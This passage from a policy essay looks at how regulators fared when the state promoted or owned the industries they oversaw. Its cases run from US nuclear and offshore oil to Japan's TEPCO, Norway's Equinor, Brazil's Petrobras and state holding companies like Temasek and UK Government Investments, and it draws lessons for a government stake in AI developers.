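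The AEC was sometimes strict. Its interim rules forced some plants to run at lower power, and in the same month it proposed cutting the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100. Its promotional role damaged research and openness more than it damaged the rules. An agency that promoted AI could likewise publish strict standards while underfunding the tests that might show those standards were inadequate.

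Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon wanted to split it during the 1973–1974 energy crisis so that one agency could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Promotion went to a research agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's five commissioners had fixed terms, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

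### What investigators found after Three Mile Island

The NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry" in a post on its history. Investigators were much less impressed after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, four years after the NRC opened. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the problem and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public.

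The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that an "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC and that the agency sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

The Kemeny Commission gave specific examples:

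- The NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and then license each plant without solving it.
- It had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but delayed because the industry objected.
- Its main inspector at the damaged reactor had completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.
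- It sometimes reduced penalties to spare companies financial hardship.

The NRC was also reluctant to order major changes because it did its full safety review only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction. A government that first examines an AI model after the developer has paid to train it would face similar pressure.

Some causes of the Three Mile Island accident had little to do with promotion. The emergency cooling system, the subject of the 1972 hearings, started as designed. Engineers at the NRC and in the industry had focused so much on the sudden break of a large pipe that they neglected small faults made worse by confused operators. An engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned 13 months earlier that operators might wrongly turn off the cooling, but nobody sent new instructions to the plants. Making the regulator more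 independent would not have corrected this neglect of small faults.

The investigators thought the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and its habits, so they wanted one administrator to replace the five commissioners and bring in new people. Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers. The NRC granted no full-power licences until August 1980 and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site.

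In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, shut all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. The NRC did not let any of them restart until 1988, and one stayed closed until 2007. A federal regulator was therefore willing to keep a federal company's reactors idle for years, at great cost to the company. But this happened after Three Mile Island had embarrassed the NRC, so the split may not be the only reason the NRC was strict.

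### The 2025 order and the government's interest in Westinghouse

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC some of the AEC's old purposes by instructing it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security alongside safety. The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider the basis of its radiation limits and finalize its revised rules by November 2026. The order also cut the expert panel that had objected to the Detroit reactor to the minimum the law requires. The administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

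When federal funding later lapsed, the NRC stopped normal operations but said it would continue some activities, including work under the order, according to a notice on its page for Wellock and Boyle's history. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

Supporters of the order argue that slow reviews also endanger people, because coal and gas plants stay open longer and pollute the air. Deadlines can also make an agency more efficient without making it careless. But an 18-month limit puts more pressure on a reviewer who finds a problem near the deadline.

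The government then acquired a financial interest in Westinghouse, the leading American reactor designer. In October 2025 it agreed to arrange financing and permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse-designed reactors, in return for 20% of any cash the company paid to its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. This right takes effect only once the government makes a final investment decision and signs binding agreements for the $80 billion of reactors. After that, the government can require Westinghouse to list on the stock market by January 2029 if the company is likely to be worth at least $30 billion. The government's interest would then become a warrant for shares worth 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion.

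These terms make the government's stake more sensitive to safety decisions than ordinary shares would be. If Westinghouse listed at $30 billion, the government's claim would be worth about $2.5 billion, or 8% of the company. A safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would reduce the claim to $1.9 billion, a loss of 24%, while ordinary shares would lose 10%.

Camacho's *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (2026) says the partnership includes help with large nuclear projects and an equity stake for the government. World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026) reported that Westinghouse confidentially submitted draft listing papers in July 2026. Its owners were then the investment group Brookfield and the Canadian uranium company Cameco, which held 49% according to Reuters' *Cameco-backed Nuclear firm Westinghouse confidentially files for U.S.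 IPO* (2026). If Westinghouse lists, the public could use its daily share price to judge the government's deal.

The NRC holds no interest in Westinghouse, and no evidence has emerged that the deal has changed any of its decisions. Trump issued his order for faster licensing five months before the deal, so the government's financial interest did not prompt it. But he now directs the promotion of nuclear power, stands to take credit for any profit and has removed an NRC commissioner. An AI safety agency would be in the same position if it were separate from the fund holding the government's shares but not protected from the White House.

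### Japan's safety agency inside the industry ministry

Japan created its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001 and put it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promotion and regulation during their careers. In 2007 the safety agency asked an electricity company to arrange for people to ask supportive questions at a public meeting about its plant.

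A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, was supposed to check the agency's work. It was formally separate but had little power and few staff. In 1993 it asked the electricity companies to draft reasons why they need not prepare for a long loss of power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power supply, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people. In July 2012 it called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. TEPCO and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of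 the site could cut all its power. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to.

TEPCO was then a listed company owned mostly by private investors. The regulators were lenient with it because their ministry wanted nuclear power to grow and because they relied on the company's expertise. Neither reason depended on the state owning shares.

### A test case in TEPCO

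TEPCO could not pay for the disaster, so in July 2012 a state-backed fund put in ¥1 trillion and took 50.1% of the voting rights. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, the new safety regulator, opened that September. It has five commissioners, who must be approved by parliament, and is attached to the environment ministry instead of the industry ministry. The law also restricts its staff from returning to agencies that promote nuclear power.

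The government had a strong financial reason to want TEPCO's reactors running again. TEPCO estimated that each restarted reactor would improve its yearly earnings by about ¥100 billion, or a little over $600 million. The government was counting on about ¥4 trillion from an eventual sale of its TEPCO shares to pay for cleaning up contaminated land. TEPCO mainly hoped to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity.

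| Date | Event at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | The regulator decides that Units 6 and 7 meet its new safety standards |
| September 2020 | A TEPCO employee enters the control room with a colleague's identity card |
| April 2021 | The regulator forbids TEPCO to move nuclear fuel there, which rules out operating the plant |
| December 2023 | The regulator lifts the ban |
| November 2025 | Niigata's governor accepts a restart |
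| January 2026 | TEPCO restarts Unit 6, then stops it after an alarm |
| February 2026 | TEPCO restarts Unit 6 again |

The regulator imposed the 2021 ban after the misuse of the identity card and the discovery that intruder-detection equipment had been broken for months in several places. It gave the plant its worst security rating and kept the ban for two years and eight months, even though the commissioners' own government controlled the company and the failure had harmed nobody. This is the strongest evidence so far that separation can work despite a large state holding.

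The case is imperfect evidence that the split worked. The regulator's staff heard about the identity card within a day or so but did not tell the commissioners for about four months, during which the commissioners endorsed TEPCO's fitness to run the plant. The ban may also have cost the state less than it seems, because the governor did not accept a restart until almost two years after the regulator lifted the ban. Public anger at TEPCO also made strict regulation popular.

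The regulator has been strict with private companies too. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga, which belongs to a company owned by electricity utilities, because there may be an active fault under it. The regulator does not appear to treat TEPCO more leniently than the rest of the industry, though there are too few cases for a proper comparison.

Pressure to restart reactors has nevertheless reached the regulator. In 2023 parliament moved the power to decide how long reactors may operate from the regulator's law to one that the industry ministry administers, and let some reactors run for more than 60 years. The regulator's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. In August 2026 the regulator gave operators more time to build mandatory anti-terrorism facilities, which averted at least one shutdown, according to *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen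 in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler 2026). The extension applied to the industry in general, so state ownership of TEPCO does not explain it well.

In November, Paraskova (2026) reported in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* that TEPCO had postponed the second restart at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of a construction problem. The delay will exceed a year because TEPCO is late in building Unit 7's anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

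The regulator's authority also has gaps, since it judges the reactors but does not approve local evacuation plans. When Niigata accepted the restart, it sought assurances from the national government about shelters and escape routes. By November 2026, Unit 6 had been running for months. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but the government had not finished improvements at any of 88 places on the evacuation roads, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

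A 5% stake in an AI developer would give the American government much less reason to be lenient than Japan had with TEPCO. But Japan's regulator could ban TEPCO from operating because the law required the company to have the regulator's permission, and no such law requires AI developers to have permission from American reviewers.

### Leasing, revenue and safety in offshore oil

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the money and inspected the rigs. Its leases were among the federal government's most important sources of non-tax income, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)*. In 2010 the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

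The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers and starting a spill that lasted 87 days. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the old agency had come to focus mainly on revenue at the expense of safety.

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan disputes much of this explanation in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). The Minerals Management Service already had separate managers and offices for revenue collection and offshore work. In its most notorious scandal, employees took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with the companies' staff. That scandal mainly involved the revenue side in Colorado, not the people who approved wells in the Gulf. Carrigan also argues that the agency favoured drilling because presidents,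 Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

When Carrigan compared federal agencies, those that combined regulation with other roles tended to perform worse on the government's own ratings. But he warns that splitting roles also has drawbacks when they depend on each other, since the officials who choose where companies may drill need to know how dangerous drilling there would be.

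His argument is more convincing for revenue than for leasing. The staff who leased the seabed and the staff who regulated drilling belonged to the same offshore programme, so their managers did have to balance development against safety. His argument also fits what happened after the split. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made little progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau also still answered to the president, as the leasing office did, and it tightened its rules on well control that year under Obama and loosened them in 2019 under Trump.

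In July 2026, the Interior Department reversed part of the split by merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stayed separate. Democrats and environmental groups said the merger undid key reforms made after Deepwater Horizon (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had already asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

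Within weeks the merged agency was both offering and regulating access to the seabed. It issued a proposed notice for the first offshore lease sale of critical minerals, which Schuler (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* as a step towards a new American industry. In August it proposed changes to the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. Its acting director, Matt Giacona, then announced that he was leaving for Halliburton, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*. Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010. It is too early to tell whether accidents or enforcement have changed since the merger.

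Salazar had split the old agency by his own order, so the department could merge the new bureaus without asking Congress. Trump could press the NRC to license faster, but he could not move it into the Department of Energy by order, because Congress had created it by statute. The American system for reviewing AI models is based on an executive order, so any separation between its reviewers and the managers of a government stake would be as easy to undo as Salazar's unless Congress wrote it into law.

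## Norway and Brazil as owners of oil companies

The United States and Japan split up their safety regulators after accidents or years of criticism. Norway divided the state's roles in the oil industry in 1972, a year after its first production, and the state still owns most of the country's largest oil company. Brazil left its oil industry to one state company, Petrobras, for more than forty years before it created a regulator. Both governments control their companies. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not give a government control, so the two countries' records are more relevant to the Sanders bill than to OpenAI's offer.

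### The Norwegian separation of roles

In June 1972 Norway's parliament unanimously approved dividing responsibility for oil among three bodies, as Gjerde recounts in *Winning agreement on a state oil company*. A ministry would make policy and award licences. A new Petroleum Directorate would collect geological data, enforce the rules and supervise safety. Statoil, a new company owned entirely by the state, would find, produce and sell oil. The industry minister would choose Statoil's directors, who would choose its chief executive.

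Statoil soon overshadowed the other two bodies. The state gave it at least half of every new licence, and its partners paid its share of the exploration costs until they found oil worth producing. Partners voted in proportion to their stakes, so Statoil could veto decisions about any field licensed after 1973, and at the Gullfaks field, where it held 85%, it could decide alone. According to Thurber and Istad's *Norway's Evolving Champion*, its first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, was an experienced Labour politician who used his influence to get better terms for the company. Civil servants resented how often Statoil got politicians to approve its projects without considering the ministry's assessment (Krogh, *Curbing the cash flow*).

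Around 1980, forecasts suggested that Statoil might control a third of the government's revenue by 2000. The Conservatives, who took office in 1981, complained that the company was becoming a "state within the state". They appointed a commission, which proposed sending much of Statoil's income directly to the Treasury and ending its veto. Labour opposed the plan for three years, then negotiated a compromise in two weeks. The compromise took effect in January 1985.

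The reform split most of Statoil's holdings between the company and the state itself. At Gullfaks the state took 73% of the field directly and left Statoil with 12%. Under new voting rules, Statoil needed the support of at least one partner. The commission's instructions ruled out any reduction in the state's overall share, so this was not a privatisation. The Conservatives wanted to stop one part of the state from overpowering the rest.

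The financial results were disappointing at first. Labour had insisted on leaving out Statfjord, Statoil's most profitable field, and the oil price collapsed in 1986. The Treasury had to pay most of the cost of developing expensive fields, while Statoil kept the income from Statfjord, a cheaper field.

Norway's experience in the 1970s shows that separate agencies may not be enough to prevent conflicts of interest. The law divided the roles clearly, but Statoil had the money and the political connections. An AI developer that became the government's main supplier and adviser could gain a similar advantage over its reviewers, even if the government owned none of its shares.

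### Private shareholders and a separate safety agency

In June 2001 Norway sold about a fifth of Statoil to private investors and listed it in Oslo and New York. With private shareholders, Statoil was no longer suited to managing the state's own oil fields, so a new state company, Petoro, took over. Statoil changed its name to Equinor in 2018, and the state owned 67% of it in September 2026, according to Equinor's *Our shareholders*.

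Safety supervision stayed with the Petroleum Directorate for longer. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized and killed 123 people. The government responded by making the directorate coordinate the many agencies that inspected offshore installations. The directorate also helped manage Norway's oil resources, so it combined the two roles, as the American Minerals Management Service did.

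In January 2004 the directorate's safety division became a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority. The change was smaller than it sounds because, according to the agency's own *Our history*, the safety division already answered to the labour ministry while the resource division answered to the oil ministry.

### A separate regulator that rarely punished anyone

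Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined the safety authority's work from 2013 to 2017. The authority could fine companies but had never done so, and it had halted operations only once. It usually ordered a company to fix a problem and then trusted the company's word that the problem was fixed.

Five serious incidents at Equinor between 2004 and 2016 shared many underlying causes, although the authority had repeatedly ordered the company to learn from them. After the last one, on the drilling rig Songa Endurance, Equinor's own investigators found that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety. The authority also knew about repeated gas leaks and a maintenance backlog at Equinor's Mongstad refinery, but in 2016 it audited the refinery's management system without checking the equipment. The refinery had a serious gas leak later that year.

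The authority was just as trusting with the Italian company Eni, which ran the Goliat platform. Inspectors kept finding electrical and other equipment that could ignite leaking gas. The authority still let Eni start up the platform in January 2016 and did not stop production until autumn 2017. It had asked Equinor, which owned part of the field, to check whether Eni was ready. Equinor reported that much work remained, but its report came after the approval, and the authority never asked to see it.

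The labour minister, Anniken Hauglie, replied that the auditors' four cases were unusually demanding projects and were not typical of the authority's work. The auditors answered that they had chosen installations that particularly needed supervision and that the authority had watched these more closely than most.

The report is good evidence that a separate regulator can be lenient, but weak evidence that state ownership caused the leniency. Three of the four cases involved Equinor, about as many as one would expect by chance, since Equinor runs over 70% of Norway's oil and gas activity. The only platform that the authority shut down in those years was Eni's, but a single shutdown is little evidence of favouritism. The auditors blamed the authority's reliance on trust, and it had trusted Eni as well as Equinor.

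Norway's tax system is another reason to doubt that the shares mattered much. The state takes 78% of offshore oil profits in tax. Suppose Equinor owned a whole field and a shutdown cost it 100 million kroner in profit. The state would lose 78 million in tax and, as owner of 67% of Equinor, about 15 million of the remaining 22 million. The shares would therefore add only about a fifth to the tax loss, and the state would lose the same 78 million if a private company owned the field. If the risk of losing revenue makes Norwegian regulators lenient, it should make them lenient towards every oil company.

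Other Norwegian authorities have been tougher on Equinor. In *NOK 720 million fine and confiscation for Equinor*, Økokrim, the police unit for economic and environmental crime, accuses the company of neglecting maintenance at the Mongstad refinery for decades. One leak released 40 tonnes of gas that could have killed several employees. The Norwegian Environment Agency and the campaign group Bellona had reported the case in 2020. Equinor (2025) replied that it had discovered and reported the emissions itself, and denied failing in its duty to maintain the refinery. It rejected the penalty, which sent the case to court.

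Norway's oil ministry used to hold the state's Equinor shares while also handling cases and complaints about the industry. Members of a parliamentary committee objected to the combination, and the government transferred the shares to the trade ministry, according to EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership*. That brought Norway closer to the OECD's guidelines. But in May 2023 the government moved the safety authority from the labour minister to the oil and energy minister. It wanted one ministry to handle both safety and security because of the threats facing the industry, according to Petro.no's *Olje- og energiministeren overtar ansvaret for Petroleumstilsynet*. The ministry responsible for developing Norway's oil now also oversees the agency that can stop production. Japan's industry ministry had a similar dual role in nuclear power before Fukushima.

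Norway's restraint as an owner has also been expensive. Equinor lost more than $20 billion on its American business. Hart Energy reported that a parliamentary committee concluded the oil ministry had been too passive in its dialogue with the company. A government with a passive stake in an AI developer might likewise be late to learn of serious trouble.

### Petrobras and its new regulator

Brazil created Petrobras in 1953 and gave it a monopoly on producing and refining oil. A government council formally supervised the industry, but Petrobras had the geologists, the data and the money, so it did much of the regulating itself. A constitutional amendment in 1995 allowed competition, and a 1997 law created the National Petroleum Agency, whose directors have fixed terms and need the Senate's approval. The agency made Petrobras give up many of its exploration areas and in 1999 began holding auctions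 open to all companies.

The agency had had little time to build up safety expertise when explosions on the P-36 platform killed eleven workers in March 2001. The platform sank five days later. Investigators from the agency and the navy blamed design faults and failures to follow operating and maintenance procedures. The agency did not issue comprehensive rules on managing offshore safety until 2007, ten years after the law that created it.

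The 1997 law also did nothing to keep ministers off Petrobras's board. Dilma Rousseff chaired it from 2003 to 2010, first as energy minister and then as the president's chief of staff. Guido Mantega, the finance minister, succeeded her when she ran for president. Mantega was responsible for controlling inflation, and the company he chaired sold most of the country's fuel.

From 2011 to 2014 Petrobras often sold petrol and diesel for less than it paid to import them, so it lost more when Brazilians drove more. The total loss is estimated at tens of billions of dollars, and Petrobras's debts rose above $100 billion. Private investors owned about half of the company and bore about half of the loss. The government held prices down through Petrobras's board, so the petroleum agency had no part in the decision.

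In this episode, Brazil's government gave up much of the value of its shares to keep fuel cheap, which suggests that a government shareholder won't always put that value first. Sanders also wants a public owner to accept lower profits, but Brazil's government accepted them to hold down inflation, not to improve safety.

Political control of appointments also allowed corruption. From 2014, police and federal prosecutors in an investigation called Operation Car Wash uncovered a cartel of construction companies that overcharged Petrobras and shared the money with its executives and with politicians. The politicians' parties had helped those executives get their jobs. The oil regulator had no responsibility for the company's contracts. Petrobras wrote off about $2 billion for the overpayments. Brazil's Supreme Court later annulled many of the convictions because of how judges and prosecutors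 had handled the cases.

In 2016 Brazil barred ministers, and representatives of a company's regulator, from the boards of state-controlled companies. A Supreme Court judge suspended part of the ban in 2023, but the full court upheld the ban in 2024.

### Drilling near the mouth of the Amazon

The clearest recent conflict between the Brazilian state's roles as owner and regulator involves Ibama, the federal environmental agency, which belongs to the environment ministry. Petrobras wanted to drill an exploratory well about 175 kilometres off the coast of Amapá, in the Foz do Amazonas (mouth of the Amazon) basin. Ibama refused permission in May 2023 because it found the company's plans for rescuing wildlife after a spill and for communicating with Indigenous communities inadequate. It had also refused the French company Total in the same area in 2018, so at first it treated Petrobras no more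 leniently than a private company.

Petrobras appealed, and politicians took its side. In February 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained publicly that Ibama was part of the government but seemed to be working against it. Ibama's analysts recommended another refusal that month, but in May the agency's president, Rodrigo Agostinho, approved the outline of the wildlife plan and let the process continue. Petrobras then carried out a large emergency drill, and Ibama issued the licence in October 2025.

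| Date | Event after the licence |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Petrobras starts drilling |
| January 2026 | Drilling fluid leaks and work stops |
| February 2026 | Work resumes |
| August 2026 | Petrobras confirms that it has found hydrocarbons |
| September 2026 | Petrobras has a licence for three more wells |

Petronotícias reported the leak and the month-long stoppage in *PETROBRÁS JÁ ESTÁ A 500 METROS DE ATINGIR O RESERVATÓRIO DE MORPHO*, and Sputnik Brasil reported the discovery in *Petrobras anuncia primeira descoberta de petróleo na foz do Amazonas* (2026). Under the licence for the additional wells, Petrobras can use a second drilling ship only after adapting it to collect rock cuttings and letting Ibama inspect it, according to Petronotícias' *IBAMA CONCEDE LICENÇA PARA PERFURAÇÃO DE NOVOS POÇOS NA BACIA DA FOZ*. The government has meanwhile approved another 86 areas in the wider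 region for study, as Damásio (2026) reported in *Novos blocos de petróleo em estudo avançam sobre área ampliada da Foz*.

Ibama's refusal delayed the well by more than two years. Petrobras added a wildlife rescue centre in Oiapoque, much closer to the well, and had to demonstrate its emergency response. Ibama would not have obtained these measures if it had simply deferred to the state's oil company. But Ibama's president set aside his own analysts' advice three months after Lula complained, so the pressure probably had some effect.

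Ownership was only one possible reason for that pressure. Amapá is a poor state whose politicians wanted jobs and royalties, and Brazil expects output from its largest existing fields to decline in the 2030s. Private companies also stood to gain if Ibama became more permissive, since ExxonMobil and Chevron won exploration areas nearby in 2025. Lula might have pressed for drilling even if Petrobras had been private, but he would have had less say over whether the company kept trying. Total, a private company, gave up after Ibama refused it a licence.

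A similar dispute could arise over AI. A reviewer might recommend holding back a model, the president might complain that the agency is obstructing the country, and the agency's head might then find a way to approve it. Publishing the reviewer's advice would not prevent this, but it would show the public when the head had overruled the reviewer, as publication did in Brazil.

### Ten oil-producing countries compared

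Development organisations have recommended the Norwegian division of roles to many other countries. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) tested this advice in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* by comparing how ten oil-producing countries organised their industries and how well those industries performed. They concluded that an oil industry can do well without separating these roles. The countries where separation had worked had both capable institutions and real competition between political parties.

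They argue that separation requires enough skilled people to staff a ministry, a regulator and an oil company. If a country has only a few dozen good petroleum engineers, dividing them among three bodies can leave all three weak. Separation also requires politicians who cannot simply overrule the regulator. A leader without serious rivals can do that whatever the law says, so a separate agency may add little.

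| | Capable institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Competing parties | Separation can work well, as in Norway | Neither arrangement works easily, as in Nigeria |
| Unchallenged leader | One body can often do all the jobs adequately | One body may do better until the country has more expertise |

*The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version of the research that covered eight countries, uses Nigeria as its example of the hardest case. No Nigerian leader can control the whole industry, but the institutions are too weak to make separation work. It recommends gradually improving technical skills instead of reorganising the institutions.

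Angola shows why a system that combines the roles is fragile. Its state oil company, Sonangol, also regulated the industry, and the foreign companies it oversaw raised output to nearly two million barrels a day by 2008. In 2016 President José Eduardo dos Santos put his daughter in charge of Sonangol. His successor dismissed her the next year and moved regulation to a new agency in 2019.

Ten countries are very few for testing a theory with two conditions. If they were spread evenly, each box of the table would hold two or three countries, and a different judgement about one country's institutions could change the result. Strong institutions could also explain some of the success attributed to separation. Patrick Heller, one of the three researchers, later worked on the question with Valerie Marcel. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's summary of that work, countries with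 little expertise had more technical and economic success when they concentrated resources in the national oil company, but too much concentration could make the company less accountable.

The comparison also measured the oil industry's performance, not its safety. A company that regulated itself and doubled its output would count as a success even if more of its workers died. A government that put its few AI experts into one state-backed developer might likewise get better models, but nobody outside the developer could judge whether they were safe.

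### Experts who do not depend on the company

The United States has competing parties and strong institutions in general, which would put it in the same category as Norway. But a country can have good courts and tax collectors and still lack people who can evaluate a frontier model. Norway similarly lacked expertise in oil in the 1960s. Thurber and Istad credit much of its later success to civil servants who deliberately built up their own knowledge of the industry so that they did not have to rely on what the companies knew.

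Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist who had worked for a foreign-owned oil company in Iraq, moved to Norway in 1968 and analysed test-well results for the industry ministry. He later ran the directorate's resource division. *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen, 2025) argues that histories of Norwegian oil policy have overlooked foreign experts like him. An AI agency could also recruit people with industry experience, provided they no longer owned shares in a developer and did not expect to return to one soon.

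Norwegian officials also learned from the licensing system. Each company had to apply separately, so the government received several competing analyses of the same part of the seabed and could compare them. AI reviewers could similarly ask every leading developer to run the same test for a dangerous ability and hand over the full results. A developer that understated the danger would then stand out, unless the others did too.

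Brazil's experts have been less separate from Petrobras. Magda Chambriard worked there for about two decades before joining the petroleum agency, which she led from 2012 to 2016. She became Petrobras's chief executive in 2024. Such careers are hard to avoid in a country where one company trains most of the specialists, and they do not prove that anyone was lenient. But a reviewer who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and this could influence the reviewer more than the value of the government's shares.

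Skilled staff also have to check that companies fix the faults they find. Norway's safety authority had competent engineers who found the dangerous equipment at Goliat several times, but it then accepted Eni's assurances that the problem was fixed. An AI agency would need the right to retest a model after the developer said it had corrected a fault, and enough computing power to do so without the developer's help. It would also need managers willing to stop a release after the second or third broken promise.

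Norway's auditors were able to expose the authority's leniency because the authority had kept records of its inspections, orders and approvals, and because the auditors reported to parliament instead of to a minister. The Government Accountability Office could expose leniency in American reviews of AI models if Congress required the reviewers to record what they found, what they asked the developer to change and why they approved the model.

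## Whether holding companies keep ministers at a distance

Norway moved its Equinor shares from one ministry to another, and Brazil for years let ministers chair Petrobras. Other governments manage their shares through an arm's-length holding company that sits between ministers and state-owned companies. Singapore's Temasek and UK Government Investments are examples, and Kalash's proposed fund for AI shares would be another. China's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) does a similar job from inside the government.

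A holding company that worked well would prevent a minister from quietly helping an AI company, for example by asking a regulator to hurry, but would still let bad news about the AI company reach the regulator. An arrangement that achieves one of these aims can easily prevent the other.

| | Temasek | UK Government Investments | SASAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company owned by the finance minister | Company owned by the Treasury | Government commission |
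| Who appoints its leaders | The minister, with the President's agreement | The Treasury | The Communist Party and the central government |
| What ministers may instruct | No business decisions, by its own account | Varies by company | Almost anything |
| What it publishes | Yearly review with a summary of group accounts | Annual report and accounts | List of companies and rules for grading their managers |

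### Temasek's reserves and its regulators

Singapore set up Temasek in 1974 to hold the government's businesses, and it now invests worldwide, including in Anthropic. According to Temasek's *Governance and Leadership*, the government does not direct Temasek's investments or other business decisions, except to protect its past reserves, which are those Temasek built up before the current government's term. The board must get approval from the President, whom voters elect separately, before it draws on these reserves. For example, if Temasek had built up $300 billion by the start of the term and earned $20 billion since, it could pay out the $20 billion but would need the President's approval to pay out more.

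According to Temasek (2021), the President must also agree when the finance minister appoints or removes a director, and when the board appoints or removes the chief executive. The company may sell investments only at fair market value. These rules make it hard for a government to spend its predecessors' savings or to sell assets cheaply to friends. They don't cover what a minister says to a regulator, because lenient supervision doesn't reduce the reserves.

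Temasek has published its portfolio's performance every year since 2004, and a large international firm audits its accounts (Temasek, 2023). Critics are more concerned about its leaders' ties to government. Ho Ching ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021, and her husband, Lee Hsien Loong, was prime minister for most of that time. Teo Chee Hean, a former deputy prime minister, became chairman in 2025. A statement carried by Caproasia praised the insights he would bring from 53 years of public service. Such ties do not prove that ministers steer investments, but a minister could ask a former colleague for a favour without needing any legal power.

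Singapore's regulators have nevertheless been strict with DBS, the country's largest bank, in which Temasek owned a stake of a little under 30%. In November 2023, after repeated failures of DBS's online banking, the Monetary Authority of Singapore barred the bank from new business ventures for six months and kept in place a requirement that it hold about S$1.6 billion of extra capital. In 2022, the Monetary Authority had imposed a smaller capital requirement on OCBC, a bank that Temasek did not own, for its poor response to a scam. The two failures were different, but the comparison does not suggest that DBS got easier treatment.

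The roles were not fully separate, because Lawrence Wong, then finance minister, was in charge of the ministry that owned Temasek and also chaired the Monetary Authority. The OECD's guidelines advise against combining these roles. The penalty also cost DBS little, since the bank still made a record profit that year. Customers had seen the failures for themselves, and a regulator would find it harder to be strict about a danger that only the company knew about.

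Temasek's distance from the companies it invests in can leave it badly informed. It spent about eight months examining FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, before investing $275 million for stakes of roughly 1%. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Temasek wrote off the whole investment. A jury later convicted FTX's founder of fraud.

### The British government's rescued banks

UK Government Investments grew out of two bodies. The Shareholder Executive began in 2003 as a team of civil servants, partly because auditors had criticised how departments managed the companies they owned. UK Financial Investments opened in 2008 to hold the shares the Treasury acquired in the financial crisis. These came to more than 80% of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and about 43% of Lloyds. The Treasury told UK Financial Investments to manage the shares commercially and let the banks' boards run the banks.

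Ministers kept some control anyway. In 2009 the Treasury made both banks promise to lend more, and in 2012 the head of RBS gave up a bonus after politicians objected to it. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards called UK Financial Investments a fig leaf for government control. But these interventions were public, so voters and other shareholders could judge them.

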